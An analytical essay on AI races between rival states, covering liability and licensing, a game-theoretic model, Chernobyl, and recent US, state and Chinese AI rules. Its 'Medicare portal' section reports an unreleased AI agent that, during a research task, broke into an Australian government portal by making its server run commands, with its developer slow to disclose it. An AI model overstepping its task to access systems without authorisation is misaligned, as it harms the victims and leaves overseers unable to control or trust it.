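# Rival states without a common regulator as a limit on domestic AI governance

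## The case that AI races are an ordinary regulatory problem

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, court decisions and industry standards that shape how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Apart from the European Union's rules, nearly all of its binding law is national. A legislature can set rules for firms on its territory, and its courts can make those firms pay damages. But across the border another government has final authority, which lawyers call sovereignty, and nobody can force that government to adopt a rule it has not accepted. Sovereignty matters for AI because the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time) are mainly in two rival states, the United States and China.

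Competition among AI companies may reward whoever spends least on safety. Optimists regard this as a familiar problem that countries have solved in other industries by making firms pay for accidents, requiring permits and letting customers punish bad products. The objection is that these remedies depend on a common regulator, meaning one authority that can enforce its rules on every competitor in a market. AI has no such regulator internationally, and at best a weak one within individual countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law.

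### Old races and how they ended

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the optimists' case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define an AI arms race as two or more competitors, whether companies, governments or militaries, deploying increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight, so that careful competitors lose out to reckless ones.

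They diagnose the problem among companies as an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who chose the activity. For example, a nineteenth-century steamboat owner who ran his boilers too hard saved money on every trip, but his passengers were hurt when a boiler burst. Passengers couldn't judge a boiler before boarding, so he lost few customers, and a more careful rival had to charge extra for safety that nobody could see.

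Narayanan and Kapoor's list of American industries that went through such a race includes steamboats, mining, meatpacking (where both the food and the work were dangerous), garment factories with poor fire safety, and early aviation. Once regulation made companies bear the cost of their own safety practices, they say, "the race goes away". They don't say how long each race ran before regulation ended it, but their dates suggest that it sometimes took decades (mining spans the nineteenth century and part of the twentieth).

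### What liability, licensing and market discipline do to a firm's costs

In a hypothetical case, a developer can spend $10 million on testing that cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%. The testing prevents $20 million of expected harm (4% of $500 million), so it is worth its price. But if the harm would fall on strangers, the developer pays for the testing and gets none of that benefit.

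Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under full liability, the developer itself expects to save the $20 million, so it runs the test without being ordered to. The incentive shrinks when victims can't collect in full. A company worth $100 million can lose no more than that, so its expected saving is only 4% of $100 million, or $4 million, which is much less than the test costs. Narayanan and Kapoor raise an extreme version of this problem: if a company is so large that its failure takes much of society down with it, its later bankruptcy is little consolation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further and denies that liability or fines can deter an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

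Licensing requires official permission to begin or continue an activity. It applies before any accident and doesn't depend on how much money the firm has. If the product would earn $50 million and the agency won't approve it untested, the developer spends the $10 million on testing, however likely it thinks an accident is. After launch, the developer still has a reason to comply because it could lose the licence. This assumes the agency knows which test to require and can stop unlicensed products.

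Market discipline is pressure from customers, insurers and investors who avoid unsafe products or charge more to be involved with them. An insurer that covers the whole accident expects to pay out $25 million without the test and $5 million with it, and sets its premium to match. No official has to act, but somebody has to be able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Buyers usually can't, on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which is why they count labelling and certification among the regulator's methods. (Liability insurers also depend on the courts: if nobody can sue the developer, it has little reason to buy the policy.)

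All of these domestic tools work better when a common regulator holds competing firms to the same rules. If a second developer can skip the test, it spends $10 million less and may reach the market months sooner, and the careful firm may lose the sales that would have paid for its test. Under a common regulator, both firms bear the $10 million. Customers may pay more, but neither firm can gain an advantage by escaping the rule, and a company that wanted to be careful can now afford to be.

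### Four self-driving companies

As an example from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture. It deployed conservatively, volunteered information about its performance, and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively and had worse outcomes. Tesla was also aggressive, and critics often accused it of using its customers as beta testers. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax safety culture.

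By April 2025, when the essay appeared, Waymo was ahead. Cruise had lost its licence and was due to shut down within the year, and Uber had been forced to sell its unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and it was not yet clear how much its attitude to safety would hurt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference. They say the lost licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, and that safety was a factor in Uber's failure. Regulation was fairly light. Federal, state and local bodies set standards and gathered evidence, with the power to revoke a licence held in reserve.

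Four companies are a small sample, and one of them has no result yet. The case is also better evidence for licensing than for market discipline alone, because an official decision set Cruise back. Several agencies shared the oversight, but rivals in the same city had to satisfy the same ones. A company could not run robotaxis in San Francisco from beyond the reach of American officials, but it may be able to sell a chatbot there over the internet.

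Narayanan and Kapoor add a case that went badly. Social media companies arguably neglected safety in the algorithms that choose what users see, TikTok's success pushed its competitors towards feeds with more recommended material, and regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product failure, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute which harms social media causes. Transport also had more than a century to develop its safety standards. Some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media, they conclude, so governments should gather evidence early. (TikTok's parent at the time, ByteDance, is Chinese, but their explanation doesn't turn on that.)

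### Why states might not race

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about countries that doesn't depend on a common regulator. A government that lets unsafe AI into its hospitals and onto its roads mostly injures its own people. The steamboat owner could leave his passengers to suffer the harm from an explosion, but a country has far less opportunity to shift harm onto foreigners. So Narayanan and Kapoor see "no straightforward reason to expect arms races between countries".

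They use nuclear technology as an example. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power. The safety impacts of power stations were local, and in many countries a public backlash severely held the industry back. They think nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with otherwise benign AI.

They also looked for signs of a race and found none. The European Union had taken a precautionary approach to digital technology, while the United States preferred to wait for known harms. Talk of a contest between the United States and China had not clearly slowed regulation in either country. American state legislatures introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens, and most high-risk sectors already had rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. A count of bills is weak evidence, though, because it doesn't show how strict the laws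 are or what legislators would have passed without a rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor qualify this argument. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their claim that harm stays at home covers accidents, not misuse such as a cyberattack on a foreign country. They also acknowledge that in a great-power conflict, policymakers might accept less safety at home so that their own AI industry wins. In April 2025 they saw no sign of this in AI adoption. American rhetoric about China was about building models and had not led to a rush to use AI carelessly. They still wanted the safety community to keep pressing policymakers, and they wanted international cooperation to play an important role.

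Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize adoption because of their broader theory. In a later guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they restate its core claims that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the long path from a new capability to its effects on society gives governments many places to intervene. If that holds, a race to build models is tolerable so long as each country controls how the models are used.

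Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics are at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of improving itself and will end up far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor allow for. On that view, the danger may lie in developing AI, which a country's rules for using it in hospitals and cars don't cover, however good they are.

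### The objection, step by step

Someone could accept everything above about steamboats and Cruise and still doubt that the same remedy would work for frontier AI, on the following grounds.

1. A frontier developer can gain on its rivals by spending less on safety, as long as other people bear most of the cost of an accident.
2. Liability, licensing and market discipline take that gain away only where a court, an agency or a market can impose a cost on the developer.
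3. The leading developers answer to different sovereign states, and no common regulator stands above those states.
4. A developer under strict rules can therefore move the activity somewhere laxer, or its government can decline to make the rules strict for fear that foreign developers will pull ahead.
5. Some of the resulting harm is cross-border harm: it falls outside the country whose rules allowed the activity, so strict countries suffer from the laxity of others.
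6. Hence no country can end the race with its domestic tools alone.

The fourth step contains two problems. One is firm mobility, a company's ability to place its legal seat, staff, computers or sales in another jurisdiction. Doing so to get lighter rules is called regulatory arbitrage. The other is state rivalry, competition between governments that makes each reluctant to burden its own developers. Either problem can exist without the other. If American companies could not leave the country, Chinese developers would still compete with them, and Washington might still hesitate to burden them. Two friendly governments with no wish to outdo each other could still lose companies to a third country with lighter rules.

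People often treat the race between companies and the race between countries as one. *AI governance through global red lines*, for example, warns of a "race to the bottom" among both countries and companies. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) comes closer to separating them. He describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and thinks that only money and physical limits constrain either.

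In their argument about countries, Narayanan and Kapoor in effect deny that much accidental harm crosses borders. If they are right, each government has its own reasons to be strict, and rivalry between states does much less to limit domestic regulation. Companies' ability to relocate matters less too, because Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, and a company that moves its headquarters must still follow the rules of the country where its customers are. Grace (2026) offers a different reply in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She doubts that going fast is clearly good for the racer, even on selfish grounds. A government that agreed with her would have less to fear from a faster rival.

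The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy and run it. The model can therefore reach a country whose regulator would have refused it a licence, without any company relocating. In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, and that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. They conclude that governments should not require licences to release models, and should invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. On licensing, then, they agree with much of what the objectors say about borders but reach a different conclusion.

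### Who appeals to aviation, ozone and arms control

People who want a remedy that works across borders tend to cite various precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation ended aviation's early safety race, and that the industry now holds AI to its existing safety standards because regulators can penalise companies that fall short. *AI governance through global red lines* likens limits on AI behaviour to the safeguards that prevent plane crashes and reactor meltdowns. Both sources draw lessons about what regulators should demand of a company, and neither explains how countries came to agree on common rules for aircraft.

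The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025 to press governments for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The campaign's organisers (who caution that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views) cite an example that Narayanan and Kapoor do not use, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out ozone-depleting substances, as proof that such cooperation is possible. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda that appeared on the Alignment Forum in November 2025, also favours red lines but lists the conditions that made the protocol possible as something still to be investigated.

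The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites three arms control treaties. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention were negotiated during the Cold War, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The organisers acknowledge that AI has no single global authority. They want a treaty to stop companies from moving to laxer jurisdictions, national agencies to license advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that countries comply. A plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July also depends on such checks, since it asks the United States and China for a "verified slowdown".

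Kapoor and Narayanan are less hopeful about the nuclear precedent. In their reply to Thompson, they write that non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They add that states could partly enforce it only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck for which they see no equivalent in AI.

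## How a rival state changes the choice between strict and lax rules

States would still compete even if AI companies couldn't leave their home countries. A simple model can show when this rivalry alone is enough to make a government choose lax rules. The numbers in it are illustrative and don't estimate real quantities.

Two states each choose strict or lax safety rules for their AI developers. Four quantities matter:

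- *c* is what strict rules cost the state that adopts them, in testing, delay and products that never launch.
- *H* is the expected harm from one state's lax rules, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability.
- *h* is the share of *H* that falls at home. The rest falls on the other state.
- *g* is what a state gains by being lax while its rival is strict, such as a commercial or military lead. The rival loses the same amount.

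If the rival is strict, a strict state loses *c*. A lax state suffers *hH* at home but gains *g*, so its net loss is *hH* − *g*. Strict rules are therefore better if *hH* exceeds *c* + *g*.

If the rival is lax, this state suffers harm worth (1 − *h*)*H* from abroad whatever it does. If it is strict, it also loses *c* + *g*. If it is lax, it instead loses *hH* from its own laxity, but not *g*, because neither state has a lead. Strict rules are again the better choice only if *hH* exceeds *c* + *g*. A government in this model therefore doesn't need to guess what its rival will do, because this condition is the same either way.

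Each state loses *c* if both are strict and *H* if both are lax, where *H* is the harm it causes itself plus the harm its rival causes it. Both are therefore better off if both are strict whenever *H* is larger than *c*. But if *hH* is also smaller than *c* + *g*, each government will still choose lax rules.

The table gives one state's losses for *H* = 10, *c* = 2 and three combinations of *h* and *g*.

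| | *h* = 0.9, *g* = 3 | *h* = 0.3, *g* = 3 | *h* = 1, *g* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states strict | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| This state lax, rival strict | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| This state strict, rival lax | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Both states lax | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When 90% of the harm stays at home, *hH* is 9, which is more than the 5 of *c* + *g*, so both states choose strict rules without any agreement. If only 30% stays at home, *hH* falls to 3 and both choose lax rules, so each loses 10 instead of the 2 it would lose if both were strict.

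The last column matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that countries have little reason to race when harm is local. Both states are lax in that column even though all the harm is local, because the prize of 9 plus the cost of 2 outweighs the harm of 10. With these numbers, any prize above 8 has that effect. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that a government in a great-power conflict might accept such a trade. Their conclusion therefore requires both that harm stays at home and that the prize for winning is modest.

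### Enforcement and reciprocity

The columns for *h* = 0.3 and *h* = 1 are examples of the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both had kept quiet. A promise to keep quiet doesn't help, since each suspect would do better by breaking it. Talks between the two governments would fail for the same reason if they produced only promises.

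Enforcement would help if the penalty for being lax were larger than the gain. When *h* is 0.3, a state saves 2 by being lax, so a penalty of just over 2 would make both states strict. A regulator can impose that penalty within a country, but between countries the other state may have to impose it.

Two states without a common regulator can still sustain an agreement through reciprocity. If they face the same choice every year, each can promise to stay strict for as long as the other does. A state that cheats saves 2 in the first year but is worse off by 8 in every later year, because both states are then lax and each loses 10 instead of 2. A government that cares even moderately about the future would keep to the deal. But each side must be able to detect cheating fairly quickly, and the choice has to keep recurring. A government that expects a single year's lead to decide the contest permanently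 has little reason to fear retaliation.

A further difficulty arises when the two states differ in how much of their own harm falls at home. Suppose the share is 90% for one state and only 30% for its rival, with *g* = 3 as before. The first state chooses strict rules out of self-interest. Its rival chooses lax ones, takes the lead, and sends most of its harm across the border. The strict state loses 12, while the lax one loses nothing on balance. The strict state's threat to go lax in retaliation is weak, because doing so would raise its own losses to 16.

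### When reassurance is enough

Some people fear a catastrophe that would hurt every country wherever it started, such as humans losing control of a powerful AI system. Suppose each state would lose *D* = 100 in such a catastrophe, and each lax state has an independent probability *p* = 0.2 of causing one. A second catastrophe would do no further damage. A state still loses 2 by adopting strict rules, but a lead is now worth 15.

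If the rival is strict, going lax exposes a state to an expected loss of 20 (20% of 100). The state saves the 2 and gains the 15, for a total of 17. Strict rules are the better choice because the expected loss is larger than that total.

If the rival already has lax rules, the state adds less danger by adopting them too, because the rival might cause the catastrophe anyway. The probability that at least one of them causes it rises from 20% to 36%. This adds 16 to the state's expected loss, but lax rules still save it 17, so they are now the slightly better choice.

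Each government therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter prefers to stay if he trusts the others to stay, but he should chase a hare if he thinks they will. In the example, both states lose 2 if both are strict and 36 if both are lax.

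Assurance, meaning good evidence that the other side will be strict, can be enough here without a penalty, because a state that is confident its rival will be strict prefers to be strict too. Being strict is better than being lax by 3 if the rival is strict, and worse by 1 if the rival is lax. Strict rules are therefore the better choice once the government puts the chance of a strict rival above 25%.

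The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in his 1978 *World Politics* article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so two states that only want security can still end up in an arms race. Jervis listed changes that make cooperation more likely. Some alter the payoffs, for example by reducing what a state gains from exploiting a cooperative rival or what it loses when a rival exploits it. Both quantities are *g* in the two-state model. Other changes make each side more confident that the other will cooperate. Doubt about the other side is the only obstacle to cooperation in the stag hunt, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state is tempted to defect even if it expects its rival to cooperate.

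Jervis also thought that the dilemma was mildest when defence had the advantage over attack, and when governments could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition seems hard to meet with AI. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, and another government watching a new data centre can't easily tell which use its owner intends.

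### What governments believe about the danger

The stag hunt depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. With *D*, *c* and *g* as above, there are four ranges:

- Below 17%, each state prefers lax rules whatever its rival does. Unless the risk is negligible (around 1% or less), this is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 17% and about 22%, each state prefers to match its rival, as in the example.
- Between about 22% and 78%, each state prefers strict rules even if its rival is lax.
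- Above about 78%, matching returns. If the rival is lax, the catastrophe will probably happen anyway, so a state gains little by being careful alone.

The kind of agreement that would work can therefore depend on what the governments believe. If a scientific finding raised both governments' estimates of *p* from 10% to 20%, they would need assurance rather than enforcement. If it raised them to 30%, they would need neither. The same finding would have less effect if only one side believed it. Suppose one government thinks *p* is 10% and the other thinks it is 20%. The sceptical government chooses lax rules whatever the other does. The worried government expects this, so its best reply is to choose lax rules too, although it would have kept to strict rules with a partner that shared its view.

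The fatalism in the top range follows from the arithmetic, but it depends partly on assuming that the catastrophe either happens once or not at all. If a country could limit the damage to itself by being careful, or if two disasters were worse than one, it would lose more by going lax.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take, which slow it down. The fastest team wins, and its precautions determine the chance that its system is safe. A parameter called enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from not caring who wins to considering it as bad as a disaster. Enmity is somewhat like the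 part of *g* that a state loses when its rival leads.

In the model's equilibrium, more enmity between teams raises the danger, and extra teams can raise it too, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Information also raises the danger, which surprised the researchers. When teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay in front.

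That result seems to conflict with the case for assurance, but the two concern different kinds of information. Assurance requires a government to know how careful its rival is, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled knowledge of how advanced its rival is. An inspector who visits a laboratory to check its precautions may well learn both. Designers of AI inspections would have to consider how to confirm that a rival is careful without also revealing, for example, that it is only three months behind.

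### How large is the prize?

A government's estimate of *g* matters as much as its estimate of the danger. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that governments have exaggerated *g*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for their belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

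Abiri doubts that a lead would last, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also disputes the claim that rules are a heavy burden, arguing that clear ones reduce uncertainty and can speed up innovation. In the model, his arguments imply that *g* and *c* are both small. If *h* is 0.3 and *c* stays at 2, strict rules become the better choice once *g* falls below 1, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears and a government that chooses lax rules is making a mistake.

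His evidence on *c* is somewhat indirect because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But the effects of a pollution limit on a factory may not predict those of a rule that delays a frontier model by six months. The shrinking performance gap is better evidence about *g*, but a gap in test scores isn't the same as an economic or military advantage. If AI starts to improve itself, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, a lead of a few months would also become much more valuable, and past gaps would not reliably predict the next one.

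If a rival can copy a new AI capability in months, the prize for developing it first is smaller. But the rapid spread of capabilities also works against strict rules. Dangerous capabilities spread too, and Abiri warns that deregulation would hand them to a country's adversaries and put bioweapons within many more people's reach. A larger share of the harm from one country's lax rules would then fall abroad, which lowers *h*. If *h* falls to 0.1, *hH* is 1, which is less than the cost of strict rules. Governments would then choose lax rules even with no prize and no race because, like the steamboat owner who ran his boilers too hard, they would bear little of the harm.

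Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play. That is good advice for a single government if he is right about *g* and if most of the harm stays within its borders. But if the prize is real, a state that is alone in refusing to play gets the worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma table. Governments choose according to the prize they believe in, so officials who expect a permanent lead will act on that expectation even if Abiri's figures should have changed their minds.

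### Nuclear power and Chernobyl

Chernobyl is the hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy with nuclear power. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant had detected the fallout that day. Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres away, kept restrictions on sheep from some contaminated hill farms until 2012.

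Even so, most of the severe harm stayed in the Soviet Union, including the deaths of plant workers and firefighters from acute radiation sickness and the evacuation of whole towns. In the model's terms, *h* was below 1 but still high, so the accident only modestly weakens the premise that harm stays at home.

The prospect of harm at home does not always lead a government to adopt strict rules. The Soviet Union ran Chernobyl-type reactors without the full containment buildings that were standard in the West, although its own people would suffer most from an explosion. One explanation is that a government weighs only the harm it has to answer for. Soviet officials faced no competitive elections and controlled the press, so harm to citizens threatened their hold on power less than it would have threatened a government that voters could remove. Wherever that is true, the value of *h* that guides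 policy is smaller than the harm a doctor or an economist would measure.

The backlash also spread to other countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990, though the accident had happened under another government's rules. An accident in a lax country can thus hurt the industry of a strict one, which gives the strict country a reason to care about foreign safety rules. States also responded to the Soviet silence by adopting, within months, a convention that requires members to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

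None of this shows that countries raced to build unsafe reactors. Chernobyl doesn't look like the result of Soviet fear that the West would win at nuclear power, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about races can still be right. The analogy is weaker on geography, because a reactor stays in one place and its fallout generally thins out with distance, while an AI system connected to the internet can reach a computer on another continent about as easily as one nearby.

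### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent, a system that can browse websites and run commands with little human direction. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California), it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

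OpenAI later explained the method in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The model had made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. However, a later article, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable When Their Agents* (Edison, 2026), lists credentials among the material retrieved. The government's full review, which might settle the point, was still unpublished in mid-November.

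The actual harm was small. When the news broke, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quoted the defence minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" in November.

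OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach was more serious. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the company's past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Albanese announced it publicly from New York on 24 September, Australian time. The Australian government was also slow, and its own systems had missed the intrusion.

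OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he called the breaches accidental and promised immediate notice in future, even when the company has only partial information. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same inquiry that his firm had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any within days. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reported that both companies acknowledged they could choose whether to tell Australia.

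Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that their claim that harm stays local was about accidents from deploying AI, and that they discuss misaligned AI, which acts against the intent of its developer or user, under a separate heading. In its *Terms of Reference* for the government's review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) also describes "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". But this reply narrows the original claim considerably. OpenAI had not released the model, no customer was using it, and nobody had told it to attack Australia. An Australian rule about how hospitals use AI, the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favour, would not have applied.

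They also expect developers to catch this sort of behaviour early. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might attempt theft, and its operators would immediately shut it down and redesign it. That correction depends on somebody noticing the behaviour, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the Australian breaches. It told the Sydney hearing that it had found them only while reviewing training incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm.

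Their preferred remedy, defences at the point of attack, works better. A portal that rejected commands from strangers would have stopped this agent without any cooperation from Washington or OpenAI. Australia's review accordingly covers stronger government networks as well as duties for AI firms. But the country under attack has to pay for those defences, so the developer's home government still has little reason to consider the cost.

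The incident shows that a developer can cause cross-border harm by accident, before it has sold anything abroad. Almost none of the direct harm fell in the United States, so *h* was close to zero, but we can't infer the average *h* from one case. Hugging Face is an American victim, and an agent that searches the web for answers probably chooses its targets by task rather than by country. If so, a large country with many computers would suffer a fair share of its own developers' accidents, and a small country that hosted a developer would suffer very little. Nobody has a reliable count of such incidents to check this against. The Australian case is known only because OpenAI searched its records and chose to report it.

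A breach with minor consequences also reveals little about *H*, the expected harm from lax rules across all the accidents that might happen. OpenAI did face some consequences, a public apology and plans for an Australian AI regulator with powers to impose penalties, which may make the company more careful next time. The episode provides no evidence about rivalry, because Australia is an American ally with no frontier developer of its own, and an American government could have ignored harm to Australians without considering China.

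## Whether governments have loosened AI rules because of rivals

In the two-state model, a government that wants a lead badly enough keeps its rules lax even when most of the harm falls on its own people. The United States, Europe and China have each loosened some AI rules and tightened others since 2023, though officials in all three have described AI as a contest that their side could lose.

### The United States

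In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the federal code. Three days later he signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" national policy, without mentioning China or any other rival, and required officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy.

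Trump's allies were more explicit, and Abiri quotes several of them. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to saddle developers with "European-style regulations". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that Biden had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

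Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. It also gives reasons unrelated to foreign rivals, namely that fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders.

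A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so this one works indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override conflicting state laws, except on a few subjects such as child safety and the states' own use of AI.

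The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 9 January 2026. It has since brought that work into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, described in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The new body will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits and its prosecutions of people who misuse AI, and will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

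### State laws that passed anyway

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

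New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after Trump's order. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A narrower but stricter Illinois law from August 2025 forbids companies to offer AI therapy, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work.

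The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure, and neither makes a developer get permission before training or releasing a model. They still impose duties that the federal government had dropped or never imposed. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reporting and to guarantee that federal law would not override state rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

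### Trump's terms for accepting guardrails

Trump gave his first sit-down interview after Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026 to the columnist Ross Douthat (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, but he didn't want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also said that the United States is in the lead and that China has no guardrails at all (Financial Express, *China has no guardrails*).

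Douthat objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump replied that whatever President Xi Jinping says there is law, according to the French journalist Vincent Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. He had made much the same point earlier on Fox News, saying that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. So Trump seems to be complaining that Chinese companies do face restrictions, but ones set at one man's discretion instead of by fixed rules.

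His offer to accept guardrails was also vague. Lautier notes that Trump doesn't object only to guardrails that nobody has written yet. But his condition is clear and follows the reasoning of the two-state model. He would accept some of the cost of strict rules (*c*) if he didn't also have to give up the lead (*g*).

### What China restricts

China's binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. American federal law required no comparable check before a chatbot's public release.

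The rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as companions, took effect in July 2026. Under the draft that regulators published in December 2025, providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, watch for emotional dependence, and have a person take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide.

Beijing has also loosened its rules. The first draft of the 2023 measures would have required every service to have a licence and all output to be accurate. Officials dropped both demands from the final version, and Reuters called the result "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

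Abiri presents the concessions in the measures as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, but he also uses the rules that remained to rebut the idea that Chinese AI is a "wild west". Both points can be true, because the final measures were looser than the draft but still stricter than anything in American federal law. The burden also seems to have shrunk with practice. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

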